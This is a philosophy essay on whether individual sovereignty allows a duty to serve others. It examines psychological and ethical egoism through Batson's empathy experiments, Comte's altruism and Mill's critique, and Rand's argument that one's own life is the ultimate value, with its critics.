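# Ethical Egoism, Altruism and Individual Sovereignty

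## What the question asks: egoism, altruism, duty and sovereignty

Ethical egoism is the view that an act is morally right if and only if, and because, it best serves the interest of the person who does it. Strict altruism is the view that each person ought always to put the wellbeing of others before his or her own. This view derives from Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who coined the word "altruism". Much everyday morality falls between the two. Individual sovereignty is a person's final authority over his or her own body, judgement and life. The question is whether a person with that authority can also have a duty to serve other people's wellbeing, or even to put it first.

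One case will serve as a test throughout. A stranger is drowning and you are the only person near enough to help. In the first version, a rescue would only get your clothes wet. In the second, you would miss a job that would have paid a month's wages, and nobody would make up the loss. In the third, the current is so strong that you would have an even chance of dying. In all three, the stranger can never repay you and nobody else will learn what you did, so neither gratitude nor reputation affects the answer.

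### Three kinds of egoism

The word "egoism" covers a claim about psychology and claims about what people should do. Psychological egoism is the factual claim that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. Ethical egoism, defined above, is about what people morally ought to do. Rational egoism is the corresponding claim about what a person has most reason to do. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002).

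The difference between ethical egoism and rational egoism is easy to miss. A rational egoist could grant that you have a moral duty to pull the stranger out, but hold that you lack sufficient reason to do it unless it benefits you. Few ethical egoists would want to separate duty from reason in this way. But an ethical egoist who tires of arguing over whether egoism counts as a moral theory can fall back on rational egoism and lose very little.

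An egoist need not leave the stranger to drown. Nobis (2020), in *Ethical Egoism*, points out that egoists might be quite generous, since nastiness rarely benefits them in the long run. But because the definition includes the words "and because", an ethical egoist holds that if the rescue is right, it is right because it is good for you, not because the stranger needs help. Whether it is right therefore depends on what counts as good for you. If self-interest is pleasure, or getting what you want for yourself, then saving a stranger who can never help you in return may well not be in your interest. Eudaimonists hold that the final end is the agent's own flourishing and that virtue is part of it, so on their view the rescue may be in your interest.

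### Why psychological egoism does not settle the matter

If psychological egoism were true, nobody could fulfil a duty to care about the stranger for the stranger's own sake. This would also be awkward for ethical egoists because, as Nobis observes, if people always pursued their own interest, and doing so were always right, nobody could ever do wrong.

The stock counterexample to psychological egoism is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist can answer that he dreaded a lifetime of guilt. That may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it true of all of them, and a man who expects to feel guilty probably already cares about doing right. Another answer is that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, and so served himself. This makes egoism true by definition, but empty. It also erases the difference between this soldier and one who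 shoves a comrade onto the grenade to save himself, since both did what they most wanted. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, attributes part of the confusion to the word "satisfaction". Satisfying a desire only means getting the thing desired, which can be somebody else's safety.

Still, nobody can inspect a dead soldier's motives. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, ran experiments instead. He began from the finding that people who feel empathy for someone in need (sympathy, compassion, tenderness) help more than people who feel little. But helpers also get something out of it, such as relief from the distress of watching or a clear conscience. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explained how to test whether this private benefit is the helper's goal. If people stop helping when they can get the benefit without it, the benefit was their goal.

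One egoistic explanation of helping is that people help to relieve their own distress. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes an experiment that tested this. Women watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had learned that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which was supposed to produce empathy, and others had learned that she was very different. Some could leave if they refused to swap, while others would have to go on watching. An easy exit reduced helping among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, but not among those who thought she was similar. One objection is that leaving the room does not clear the scene from your mind, but later experiments also offered a psychological escape, and empathy still led to helping.

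Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested whether empathy leads people to help because they fear other people's disapproval. They gave women a chance to help a lonely young woman and led some of them to believe that nobody would know if they refused. Those who felt more empathy helped more, even when they thought nobody would know. But when McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the experiment in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, the attempt to induce empathy made no detectable difference to helping. If empathy does not increase helping in this set-up, the set-up cannot be used to find out why empathy makes people help, so the secrecy test should carry little weight on its own.

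Guilt is harder to remove, so Batson's group gave participants excuses not to help. On one pledge form, participants saw that either five or only two of seven other students had agreed to help. Seeing the lower number reduced helping among people with little empathy but made no such difference among the rest. In another study, volunteers could take over someone's shocks only if they passed a qualifying task, and some heard that most students failed it. Those who only wanted to avoid guilt could then volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. Low-empathy volunteers did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, while high-empathy volunteers did better on the hard version.

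To test whether people help for the rewards of helping, the researchers measured mood. Participants expected a chance to spare someone electric shocks, and some then learned that the shocks had already been cancelled by chance. Anyone who wanted the credit should have been disappointed, but high-empathy participants' mood improved just as it did when they had helped themselves. They may instead have wanted the pleasure of seeing someone's troubles end. To test this, Batson's group told people that a needy person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of improving and let them choose whether to hear from that person again. People seeking that pleasure should choose to do so more often as the odds improve. High-empathy participants chose it more often than the others did, but the odds had no clear effect on their choices.

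Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson and Shaw thought this was probably wrong but acknowledged that they could be mistaken. Cialdini's group later argued that empathy blurs the line between self and other. They asked students to imagine someone they knew, from a near-stranger to a close relative, being evicted. A feeling of "oneness" with that person predicted willingness to help, and once the researchers controlled for it, empathic concern no longer did. May doubts that this saves egoism, because people who help do not act as if they were unsure where they end and the other person begins. On Miyazono and Inarimori's reading, the helper comes to think of both people as "we", which makes the help altruistic towards the individual and egoistic on behalf of the group.

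Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, accepts that the conclusion must stay provisional because there will always be another egoistic explanation to try. But psychological egoism is probably false, because it is a claim about every ultimate desire that anyone has, and a single exception would refute it. An exception would not refute the weaker thesis that the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. The wet-clothes rescue fits this thesis. Predominant egoism does not rule out a duty to do more, since a moral view is supposed to criticise what people do as well as describe it, but the ability to care about a stranger does not prove that you ought to.

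### How much other people's wellbeing counts

Four answers are worth keeping apart, and the drowning case separates them as the cost goes up.

- Others' wellbeing counts only as a means to your own. This is the egoist's answer. With no repayment and no witnesses, whether you should get wet depends on whether the rescue does you any good.
- It counts somewhat. The stranger's life is a reason to act in its own right, but your own interests may outweigh it. You should accept the wet clothes, probably the lost wages, and perhaps not the even chance of death.
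- It counts equally with your own. This is impartialism: your wellbeing matters exactly as much as anyone else's, no more and no less.
- It comes before your own. This is strict altruism.

Impartialism is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose your attempt is certain to save the stranger, but you have an even chance of dying. If you stay on the bank, one person dies. If you jump in, the expected number of deaths is one half. Other things being equal, an impartialist must tell you to jump, and the same holds for any risk short of certain death. But if the stranger survives only when you do, jumping brings an even chance that nobody dies and an even chance that you both do. The expected number of deaths is then one, the same as if you stay put, so an impartialist can leave the choice to you.

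A strict altruist cannot stop there, because your own survival is not supposed to weigh against the stranger's chance. The difference is plainer when less is at stake. If the stranger is safely on the bank and has only dropped a hat in the river, an impartialist compares the hat with your month's wages and tells you to go to work, but someone who always puts others' wellbeing first has to tell you to go in after the hat.

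The claim that others matter somewhat is very different from the claim that others come first, but arguments in this area often confuse the two. If you show that nobody should have to live as a servant to everyone else, you have an objection to putting others first, but you haven't shown that a stranger's life matters less than keeping your trousers dry. Likewise, someone who agrees that he should make an easy rescue is sometimes treated as having agreed to a life of service. Batson's experiments are easy to misuse here. Altruism in Batson and Shaw's sense is a motive whose ultimate goal is another person's welfare. It need not involve sacrifice, so a comforting hug can qualify even if the person giving it gives up nothing. The evidence for altruism in this sense is evidence that people can have some concern for others, and it has no bearing on whether they ought to put others first.

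### Kinds of duty

Even if the stranger's life counts for something, it doesn't follow that you must save it. A duty of aid is a moral duty, strong or weak, to make some sacrifice to help others. It is a positive duty, meaning a duty to do something for someone, while the duty not to push the stranger in is a negative duty, meaning a duty not to interfere.

An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. Someone who thinks the stranger's life counts somewhat will often put the even-chance rescue in this category, admiring the person who attempts it without blaming the one who does not. An enforceable duty is one that others may use force or legal penalties to make you perform. Whether a duty is enforceable is separate from how serious it is. Deserting an old friend in trouble may be a worse wrong than leaving a parking fine unpaid, but only the duty to pay the fine is legally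 enforceable.

An imperfect duty is a duty to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, that leaves open when, whom and how much to help. Giving to charity is the usual example, since you can choose which cause to support and when. The case of the drowning stranger fits less easily, because a particular person needs help immediately and nobody else is there to give it.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

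"Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote this in *On Liberty* (1859), and it is probably the best-known statement of the idea. Mill was arguing about when society may use compulsion against a person, and held that it may do so only to prevent harm to others. Other people mean more by the word, and at least four claims go under it:

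1. Nobody may force me.
2. I judge for myself what is right.
3. I have no duties I did not accept.
4. Nobody has any moral claim on my life.

People who hold that nobody may force them often appeal to self-ownership, the claim that people have the kind of rights over themselves that owners have over property. The claim to judge for oneself is closer to autonomy, or self-government, which for the German philosopher Immanuel Kant meant being bound only by laws that one's own reason gives.

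If you have a moral duty to make the easy rescue but the matter is left to your conscience, nobody is forcing you to wade in. You can still judge for yourself, and may well conclude that you ought to. The duty is therefore compatible with sovereignty in both of those senses. But you never agreed to look after swimmers, so if you have only the duties you accepted, this cannot be one of them. If the state will fine you for staying on the bank, that conflicts with the claim that nobody may force you, although you remain free to think the law a bad one or the fine deserved. Mill's *On Liberty* includes saving a life among the things society may hold a person to account for not doing.

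The claim that people have only the duties they have accepted implies that someone who never agreed not to push strangers into rivers has no duty to refrain. Anyone who wants to keep that prohibition has to limit the claim to positive duties, and then explain why negative duties can bind people without their agreement when positive ones cannot.

The idea that duties need acceptance also differs from the fourth kind of sovereignty, the view that nobody has any moral claim on your life. A lifeguard has accepted a duty to rescue, so her duty is consistent with the idea that duties need acceptance. But the swimmers have a claim on her while she is at work, so she would have to give up the fourth kind of sovereignty, or at least add "unless I granted it". Conversely, if you have an imperfect duty to help the needy and owe the help to nobody in particular, no needy person can demand it from you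 as a right, but you still have a duty that you never accepted.

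## Comte's duty to live for others, and Mill's narrower duty

Auguste Comte thought that everyone is born with a duty to others that they never accepted and that takes up their whole life. He formed the word "altruism" in 1851 from the Italian *altrui*, "other people's", according to an article on the Victorian Web. By then he was well known as the founder of positivism, which limits knowledge to the laws that connect observable events and excludes gods and hidden causes. In his last decade he turned it into a religion with prayers, sacraments and a salaried priesthood but no God. Believers were to worship Humanity, meaning everyone past, present and future who plays a worthy part in human life. Comte took "Live for others" as his motto in *System of Positive Polity* (1851–54), and explained what it requires in *The Catechism of Positivism* (1852) through conversations between a woman and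 a priest.

Comte thought that living for others was difficult. He counted ten emotional forces in the brain, seven egoistic and three altruistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, and thought the egoistic ones were much stronger. He saw reversing this order as the great human problem. He believed that each inclination had its own organ in the brain, which would grow with use and wither without it. This idea came from phrenology, and the separate organs do not exist, but Comte needs only the claim that people can strengthen some feelings and weaken others by habit.

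### Why the Golden Rule was too selfish

The Golden Rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you, was not enough for Comte. The woman in his *Catechism* complains that it merely regulates a personal calculation. She prefers "Love your neighbour as yourself", because it reaches people's feelings as well as their actions, but objects that it approves of self-love instead of restraining it. Comte thought the rule's religious basis, the love of God, made it worse, because this love was mostly fear and encouraged believers to think about themselves.

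The complaint that the Golden Rule is calculating is fair only if you treat people well so that they will treat you well. You can also use the rule to check that you are not making an exception of yourself, and then it covers the drowning stranger, who can never return the favour. The complaint about self-love is harder to answer. Someone who loves his neighbour as himself may weigh his own life against the neighbour's, and Comte wanted the self to rank lower than that.

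Still, Comte held that people may satisfy their own needs, and even ought to, so far as this makes them better servants of Humanity. For that reason he condemned suicide, and also the "chronic suicide" of the early Christian hermits who punished their bodies until they were too weak to pray on their knees.

Comte's main example was food. If prudence is the only reason to eat moderately, some gluttons have no reason to stop, because they can overeat for years without harm. Comte argued that any food beyond what you need to serve your family, your country and Humanity belongs in fairness to somebody else, which gives even these gluttons a reason to stop. He also thought that overeating trains people to ignore the hungry, and that indulging one appetite soon excites the others.

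So Comte's rule does not always require you to put the person in front of you first. In the case of the hat in the river, Comte could send you to work instead of into the water, because he regarded every job as a service to Humanity, but your wish for the wages would not count as a reason. In the even-chance rescue, your wish to live would carry no weight of its own on Comte's principles, and the choice would depend on what Humanity stood to lose.

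### One aim for a whole life

Comte defended this strict rule partly by arguing that it leads to happiness. He defined religion as a state of complete unity, in which a person's whole life serves a single purpose. He thought selfish desires could not supply that purpose, because they conflict with each other and meet resistance from other people. Your neighbours will resist if you try to get more land than they have, but they will probably cooperate if you try to help them. Only sympathetic feelings can therefore develop unchecked. Comte concluded that duty and happiness coincide, and that selfish people would be tempted to give up their selfishness once they had experienced the pleasures of devotion. He admitted that living this way would always take effort, but thought it would become easier because sympathy is pleasant in itself.

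Kind people probably meet less resistance than greedy ones, but people often resent help. Even if they never did, the lower resistance would show only that kindness belongs in a happy life, not that it should take up all of it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, in *Moral Philosophy*, asked why unity should be better than dispersion, and could not see how to answer this with science as Comte understood it. Comte also could not recommend altruism as a way to become happy because, as the libertarian writer George H. Smith reads him, personal happiness may follow from serving others but must never be the motive.

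### The debt to Humanity and the denial of rights

Comte had another argument, which did not depend on altruism making anyone happy. He wrote that everything you have comes from Humanity, including your life, money, talents and capacity for tenderness. A child first notices what it owes its family, and later sees that its parents passed on what earlier generations had built up. Language is the clearest case, since nobody could construct one alone. Adults depend on others just as much but easily forget it, because most of the people who feed and protect them are strangers. Even the most skilful people can return only a very small part of what they have received. Comte concluded that because we live by others, we must live for others, which he called a rigorous logical consequence.

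Comte used the same debt to deny that anybody has rights. He argued that you could not demand a service in return for your own until you had given back as much as you had already received, and even the longest working life would be too short for that. "Positivism recognises no right in anybody but the right to do his duty," the priest explains, and rights are "as absurd as they are immoral". Comte also objected that a right puts somebody's will beyond discussion. Kings had claimed this for themselves and revolutionaries for the people, and he thought neither claim made sense without a god to support it.

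This need not leave people defenceless, since Comte thought that everyone had duties to everyone else. Your neighbour would still do wrong by assaulting you. But you could not object that your body is yours, because for Comte each of us belongs entirely to Humanity. His doctrine is therefore incompatible with individual sovereignty. He did not even regard individuals as the units of Humanity. Smith (2018), in *Ayn Rand and Altruism, Part 2*, quotes his remark that it divides into states and then into families, but "never into individuals". The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand defined altruism as placing others above oneself, which describes Comte's doctrine much better than it describes ordinary kindness.

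Comte relied mainly on persuasion. His priests could advise but not command, they gave up all property so that they could not buy obedience, and anyone was free to argue against them. When he wanted women to renounce their inheritances, or people with hereditary diseases to have no children, he insisted that the choice be voluntary. But he also applauded the coup of 1851 that ended parliamentary government in France, and he expected public opinion to put strong pressure on people. A rich man whom the priests excommunicated might find nobody willing to work for him and have to produce his own food. Comte held that nobody has rights, so nobody could demand to be left alone. John Stuart Mill called the system "the completest system of spiritual and temporal despotism", except possibly that of Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits.

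The argument from debt is weaker than it looks. Someone who cannot repay a bank loan still has a right not to be beaten, because that right was never a payment for anything. Comte treated every right as a claim to services in return, which suits a right to wages but not a right to be left alone. It is also unclear to whom we owe the debt, since the people who made our language are dead and everyone alive is just as indebted. Comte answers that we owe it to Humanity as a whole. But gratitude normally has limits, and a debt we can never fully repay does not necessarily oblige us to spend our whole lives repaying it.

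### Mill's objections

Mill had been an ally of Comte, corresponding with him from 1841 to 1846 and admiring his early work on the sciences. In *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), Mill also accepted parts of Comte's later religion. He agreed that a religion can do without God, and he thought Humanity a worthy object of devotion. But he believed that Comte had gone wrong from the start by misunderstanding what a moral rule is for.

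Mill thought Comte had confused the test of right conduct with the motive for it. He agreed that the good of the human race is the ultimate standard of right and wrong, but not that people should therefore act only for the sake of that good. A baker who works for the money, for example, still feeds people. Mill wrote that nobody who acknowledged any morality would have objected if Comte had meant only that selfishness must give way when the general good requires it. But Comte, whom Mill called "a morality-intoxicated man", wanted people to be ashamed of caring about themselves at all, except as a means to helping others.

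Comte thought that selfish motives spread, with one indulged appetite exciting the rest, so a baker who works only for money may end up cheating for it. Mill believed instead that people who get a reasonable share of enjoyment are almost always kinder for it. He thought the love of domination was the only desire permanently at odds with concern for others, since nobody can satisfy it without pushing other people down. Their disagreement is about psychology, and neither man offered much evidence.

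Mill then questioned Comte's demand for unity, asking, "Why this universal systematizing, systematizing, systematizing?" He argued that humanity consists of single human beings, who may well be happier if each pursues his own happiness, under rules that protect the rest, than if each pursues only the happiness of the rest and allows himself no pleasure he could do without. People in a blockaded town should accept rationing cheerfully when there is good reason for it, but Mill did not consider such conditions the ideal of human life. He suspected that Comte had generalised from his own experience. After one happy year in love with Clotilde de Vaux, who died in 1846, Comte had concluded that affection was the only true happiness for everyone.

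Mill put this as a question, and it is really a factual one. He could have added, in support of his side, that people usually know better than others do what would make them happy, so if everyone looked after others instead of themselves, much of the effort would be wasted.

Mill also argued that Comte's ideal of happiness for all through the self-sacrifice of each is a contradiction if people really feel it as a sacrifice. The happiness of all is only the sum of each person's happiness, so if everybody experiences life as a loss, there is nothing to add up. The objection applies to making sacrifice everyone's normal condition, not to particular sacrifices, since one person's loss can bring others a larger gain. Comte could reply that devotion is a pleasure and nobody need feel any loss. That may be true of people who already love serving others, but Comte had also said that human beings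 would always need a real effort to overcome their selfishness, and that effort may well feel like a loss. Mill concluded that self-devotion has to be spontaneous, and that society should encourage it by making it pleasant, not by using blame and guilt to make everything else painful.

### What Mill asked of everyone

Mill thought Comte had made the same mistake as the Calvinists, who held that whatever is not a duty is a sin. The Catholic Church, in his view, had done better, with one standard that was enough for salvation and a higher one for saints. Mill likewise held that everyone must reach a certain degree of altruism. Those who go further deserve gratitude and honour, but those who only meet the requirement deserve no blame.

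Mill held that people must mainly avoid harming others or hindering them when they harmlessly pursue their own good. They must also keep their promises, including unspoken ones, which makes the duty larger than it first appears. Anyone who enjoys the advantages of society leads others to expect whatever help has become customary there, and deserves blame for disappointing them without just cause. As people improve, virtues that were once uncommon become common and then obligatory, while doing more than the new custom requires is praiseworthy but optional.

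Where people customarily help in emergencies, you have a duty to get your clothes wet to save the drowning stranger. You have a duty to lose the month's wages only if people there generally would, and the even-chance rescue is heroism. But in a town where everybody walks past, nobody expects help, so the argument from custom gives nobody a duty to help, even though one would want to say that people there are behaving badly. Mill could appeal to his statement that everyone must keep their private pursuits within limits consistent with the essential interests of others, since staying alive is surely one of those interests. That would also fit *On Liberty*, where he had let society hold people to account for failing to save a life. But elsewhere in the book on Comte he wrote that moral blame should only stop people from harming others or failing to do the good they have undertaken to do, and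 an onlooker in that town has done neither.

Mill's argument from custom and Comte's argument from debt both start from the premise that you owe other people something because you have benefited from living among them. Mill, however, thought you could meet this debt by doing what decent people around you normally do, and that after that your time was your own. He also left people more authority over their own bodies. He agreed with Comte that looking after your health is partly a duty to others, since illness prevents you from doing your share for them. But he had no doubt that Comte would have ignored a person's liberty to judge for himself what his body needs.

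Mill still wanted education to cultivate altruism far beyond what duty requires, and he expected that children would one day again learn to control their appetites and endure pain as an exercise. He liked Comte's idea that workers should see themselves as public servants, and their wages as what society provides so that they can continue their work. But he did not think people should be blamed for falling short of all this, whereas the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer would count much of it as duty.

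### If everyone lives for others, whose good is it?

A further objection to strict altruism applies even if nobody minds the sacrifice. If everyone lives only for others, it is unclear whose good the effort finally serves. Suppose that Anna wants only what Ben wants, and Ben wants only what Anna wants. Then neither has any basis for choosing even a meal. The same difficulty arises for their well-being. Let *a* and *b* stand for how well Anna's and Ben's lives are going. If Anna's good consists entirely in Ben's, then *a* = *b*, and if Ben's consists entirely in Anna's, then *b* = *a*. Any two equal numbers satisfy both equations, so the equations hold whether both people are thriving or both are starving.

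The best reply is that strict altruism can be a rule about whose interests come first, and people who follow it still have interests of their own. If Anna and Ben each put the other's needs first, Ben can cook for Anna because she is hungry, and there is nothing circular about that. A mother who feeds her children first can still think her own hunger matters.

Comte can use this reply only in part. He knew that people need food, protection and instruction, which he says we receive from Humanity. But he also held that people may satisfy their own instincts only as a means to serving others. If everyone follows this rule, Ben should eat so that he can cook for Anna, and Anna should eat so that she can cook for Ben. Yet cooking for someone serves them only if eating is good for them. Comte might answer that the pleasures of devotion are the final good, but devotion to others must aim at some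 good for them besides more devotion.

A strict altruist is therefore better off dropping the claim that one's own interests matter only as a means, and keeping the claim that other people's interests come first. The resulting view is consistent but can be awkward in practice. If Anna and Ben are equally hungry and have one loaf between them, each has to insist that the other take it, and whoever gives in and eats seems to have broken the rule. This problem doesn't arise for impartialism, under which they should share the loaf.

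The priority also needs a justification. If Anna's hunger matters in its own right, why should it matter less to her because it is hers? The mother can point out that her children are small and depend on her. Two adult strangers do not differ in this way, and if both people's interests matter, it is natural to conclude that they matter equally. Kant too denied any duty to put other people's happiness first, since he thought a rule of sacrificing one's own happiness would conflict with itself if everyone followed it. Comte ranked others higher because of the debt to Humanity, but Anna and Ben both owe that debt, so it gives neither a reason to rank below the other.

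## Rand's argument that one's own life is the standard of value

Ayn Rand thought that moral philosophers, including Comte and Mill, should have asked why people need values at all before asking whose good people should serve. She answered that living things need values to stay alive, and concluded that each person's own life is his or her ultimate value. If she was right, Comte's duty to live for others rests on a mistake about what value is, and the drowning stranger matters to you only through some connection with your own life.

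Rand (1905–1982) grew up in St Petersburg, lived through the Russian Revolution and left for the United States in her early twenties. Her novels *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) made her famous, and she called her philosophy Objectivism. Both novels defend egoism, but according to New Ideal's *Ayn Rand's Ethics From The Fountainhead to Atlas Shrugged* (2023), *Atlas Shrugged* added a theme about the role of the mind in human survival. That theme is central to her argument in *The Objectivist Ethics* (Rand, 1961), which she presented to a symposium at the University of Wisconsin. *The Objectivist Ethics* quotes at length from John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged*.

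### The argument in seven steps

In Rand's terms, the argument goes like this:

1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". It is always a value to someone and for something, and only a being that faces an alternative can have one.
2. The one fundamental alternative is existence or nonexistence, and only living things face it.
3. So only living things can have values.
4. Each living thing's ultimate value is its own life. Whatever furthers that life is good for it, and whatever threatens that life is evil.
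5. Plants and animals pursue their values automatically. Human beings have to discover theirs by reason, which is their basic means of survival and which they can choose not to use.
6. The standard of value for human beings is therefore "man's survival qua man", meaning survival as the kind of being a human is, a rational one.
7. Each person should use that standard to achieve, maintain and enjoy his or her own life.

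In Rand's view, the second step is consistent with the fact that a log can burn, because the log's matter only changes form, whereas an organism that stops acting to sustain itself loses its life, even though its chemicals remain. To support the third step, she asked her audience to imagine a robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged, changed or destroyed. She argued that it "would have nothing to gain or to lose", and so could have no interests or goals.

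Rand gave two reasons for the fourth step. The first is that a chain of means has to end somewhere. You want money to buy food and food to stay healthy, but none of these is worth having unless something is worth having for itself. The second is that an organism's functions, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, keep it alive. She added in a footnote that she did not credit amoebas with purposes, and meant only that their actions result in their survival. She believed that this settled the problem, usually traced to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, of how statements about what is could imply a statement about what ought to be. In her view, what a living thing is determines what it ought to do.

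Rand argued that people need ethics because they are not born with an automatic guide to survival. Hunger makes you want food, but you have to learn how to grow it and which plants are poisonous. Unlike an animal, which cannot ignore what it perceives, a person can refuse to think, and Rand regarded this refusal as the source of all other vices. Because people can plan, by survival she meant survival over a whole lifespan. Someone who lives for the moment, or will obey any thug to live another week, does not meet this standard. Neither do thieves and dictators, who in her view destroy the productive people they live off and then themselves.

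Rand distinguished the standard of value, which is human life in general and applies to everyone, from each individual's purpose, which is his or her own life. The three cardinal values that serve this purpose are reason, purpose and self-esteem, and the corresponding virtues are rationality, productiveness and pride. Rationality means accepting reason as one's only source of knowledge and guide to action, and Rand derived independence, integrity, honesty and justice from it. Productiveness means using one's mind fully in a chosen career, and does not require great talent. Pride means working on one's character as hard as on one's career, and rejecting any doctrine that treats self-sacrifice as a duty.

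### Robots, salmon and goals

Rand seldom answered objections, so her defenders have done so instead. The academic debate began with "On the Randian Argument" (1971) by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick. According to a hostile commentary, Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), Nozick asked why someone could not program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. Neera Badhwar and Roderick Long point out a simpler problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010). Rand's robot, unlike real ones, is indestructible as well as lifeless, so the example cannot show that it lacks values because it is lifeless.

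Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, uses two imaginary robots to separate the ability to feel from the possibility of being destroyed. The first will break unless it acts in certain ways, but it feels nothing. It would not care whether it broke, so it is hard to see why its continued existence should be of value to it. The second will exist forever but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it has a reason not to burn it down. In a third case, a person about to have an operation can buy an anaesthetic for five dollars. Without it the pain will be excruciating, but the operation will go equally well and the person will suffer no lasting harm. The person has an excellent reason to buy the anaesthetic, although their survival does not depend on it.

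Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, defended her example of an indestructible robot in a 1977 letter to Nozick. Nozick replied that he might never get to it, but the Ayn Rand Society has since published the letter on its website, Check Your Premises. Binswanger asked how anyone distinguishes the goal of an action from its other effects. Suppose the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it works. Neither result makes any difference to the robot, so he argued that there is no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound, and we call pumping its function partly because pumping keeps the animal alive. Binswanger concluded that nobody can form the idea of a goal, or therefore of a value, without reference to what benefits a life. He developed this view in a 1992 article in *The Monist*.

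Binswanger gives the best defence of Rand's early steps. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* restates her argument in thirteen steps and makes eight objections. One is that if a goal is only a result, as Rand's footnote suggests, then a rock rolling downhill values kinetic energy, because it acquires some. Binswanger has a good reply, which is that the energy does the rock no good. His reply to Moen's feeling robot is weaker. He wrote that a robot capable of pleasure and pain would break the conditions of Rand's example, and that pleasure and pain depend on life anyway. That may be true of how they evolved, but a being that could suffer would have something at stake however it came to exist.

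Binswanger's test also gives strange results in biology. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. Spawning does not help them survive, so by his test it could not be the goal of the journey. Huemer argues that natural selection favours whatever copies an organism's genes, so if living things have any ultimate value, it is reproduction. One could count reproduction as part of "life" in a broad sense, but then an organism's ultimate value would no longer be its own life, which the fourth step requires it to be.

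Huemer also objects that Rand's argument uses "value" in two senses. She defined it as what somebody pursues, but then concluded that life is good, which requires it to mean what is worth pursuing. She could not hold that whatever people pursue is good, because she believed that many people pursue things that destroy them. Moen reads her more charitably. On his account, she began with the observable fact that people and animals pursue things, then asked what this pursuit is for, so the second sense develops out of the first. This reading clears her of simply confusing the two senses, but it means that her definition of value cannot establish her conclusion by itself. She needs a further reason for thinking that pursuit is ultimately for the sake of survival.

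Moen accepts that life makes values possible, that living consists partly in pursuing values, and that values exist only for living agents. His example of a robot with feelings fits badly with the last claim unless the robot counts as alive. He denies that the three claims, even together, show that life is the ultimate value.

### Choosing to live

Nozick made the same point with an argument about cancer. If having values is itself valuable, and life is valuable because it makes having values possible, then cancer is valuable too, because nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got it. Counting only things necessary for *every* value would exclude cancer, but it would make being mortal a value, since by Rand's own account only something that can die can have values.

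Binswanger replied that Rand had never argued in this way. On his reading, life is the ultimate value, rather than something we value because it makes other values possible, and it becomes a moral value only when a person chooses it. Rand held that nobody has a duty to live. In her essay "Causality versus Duty" (1970), she wrote that every "must" depends on an "if". You must eat if you want to survive, and work if you want to eat. Those who choose to live need ethics to guide them, and those who do not can let nature take its course. This suits anyone who believes that people have only the duties they have accepted, since every obligation in Rand's ethics depends on the agent's own choice.

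If morality depends on choosing to live, however, it seems not to bind anyone who chooses otherwise. A suicide bomber has hardly chosen to live, but few people would conclude that he does nothing wrong. Darryl Wright, a philosopher sympathetic to Rand, answers that choosing to die without good reason corresponds to a real defect in the person, even though no moral rule forbids it. *Updates to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Entry on Ayn Rand*, a review from Check Your Premises, defends Wright on the ground that someone who has no reason to be moral can still be open to criticism. Badhwar and Long argue that if the choice expresses corruption, it is immoral after all. Wright's answer also leaves out what the bomber does to his victims, which is surely the worst thing about him.

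Few people reject life altogether, but many more want to live for the sake of something else. Anyone who follows Comte's advice to eat in order to serve Humanity chooses every day to stay alive. Check Your Premises reports that the philosopher Eric Mack raised this objection in 1984. Someone can value survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment. Rand's defenders therefore have to show that anyone who chooses to live must also make their own life the ultimate end.

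Nathaniel Branden, the psychologist who helped Rand found the Objectivist movement, thought that people contradict themselves if they deny valuing their lives, because every action depends on being alive and so implies that one values life. Irfan Khawaja compared the choice to live with the law of non-contradiction, which people have to rely on even when they argue against it. Allan Gotthelf denied that the choice is optional in the ordinary sense. Choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream is optional because both serve one's purposes equally well, but the choice to live comes before any purpose by which one could compare the alternatives.

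Moen objects that all three assume that anyone who does not make life the ultimate value has chosen death. But "both Kantians and utilitarians, it seems, stay alive," Moen writes, and a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having for itself, may value life passionately because all pleasure depends on it.

In *Viable Values*, Tara Smith tried to show why life is special. According to Khawaja's *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, she reasons that we have to pursue values because we have needs, and that we have needs because a living thing stays alive only through constant action. This explains well why people have to act, but it does not show that their action has no further purpose. Something can be necessary for an activity without being its purpose, as people need the alphabet to read novels but don't read novels for the sake of the alphabet.

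Binswanger tried to close the gap by arguing that life leaves no "spare time". He reasoned that every activity uses energy and resources, so one that does not help you to live counts against your life, even if, like an unhealthy habit, it does not kill you today. But suppose a woman with a secure income spends her Sundays looking after lame donkeys and dies no sooner for it. Binswanger could say that she should have spent them making her life safer, but he would then have to say the same to a composer working on an opera, unless finishing it was likely to prolong the composer's life. Rand admired great achievements in art, but not because they prolonged the artist's life.

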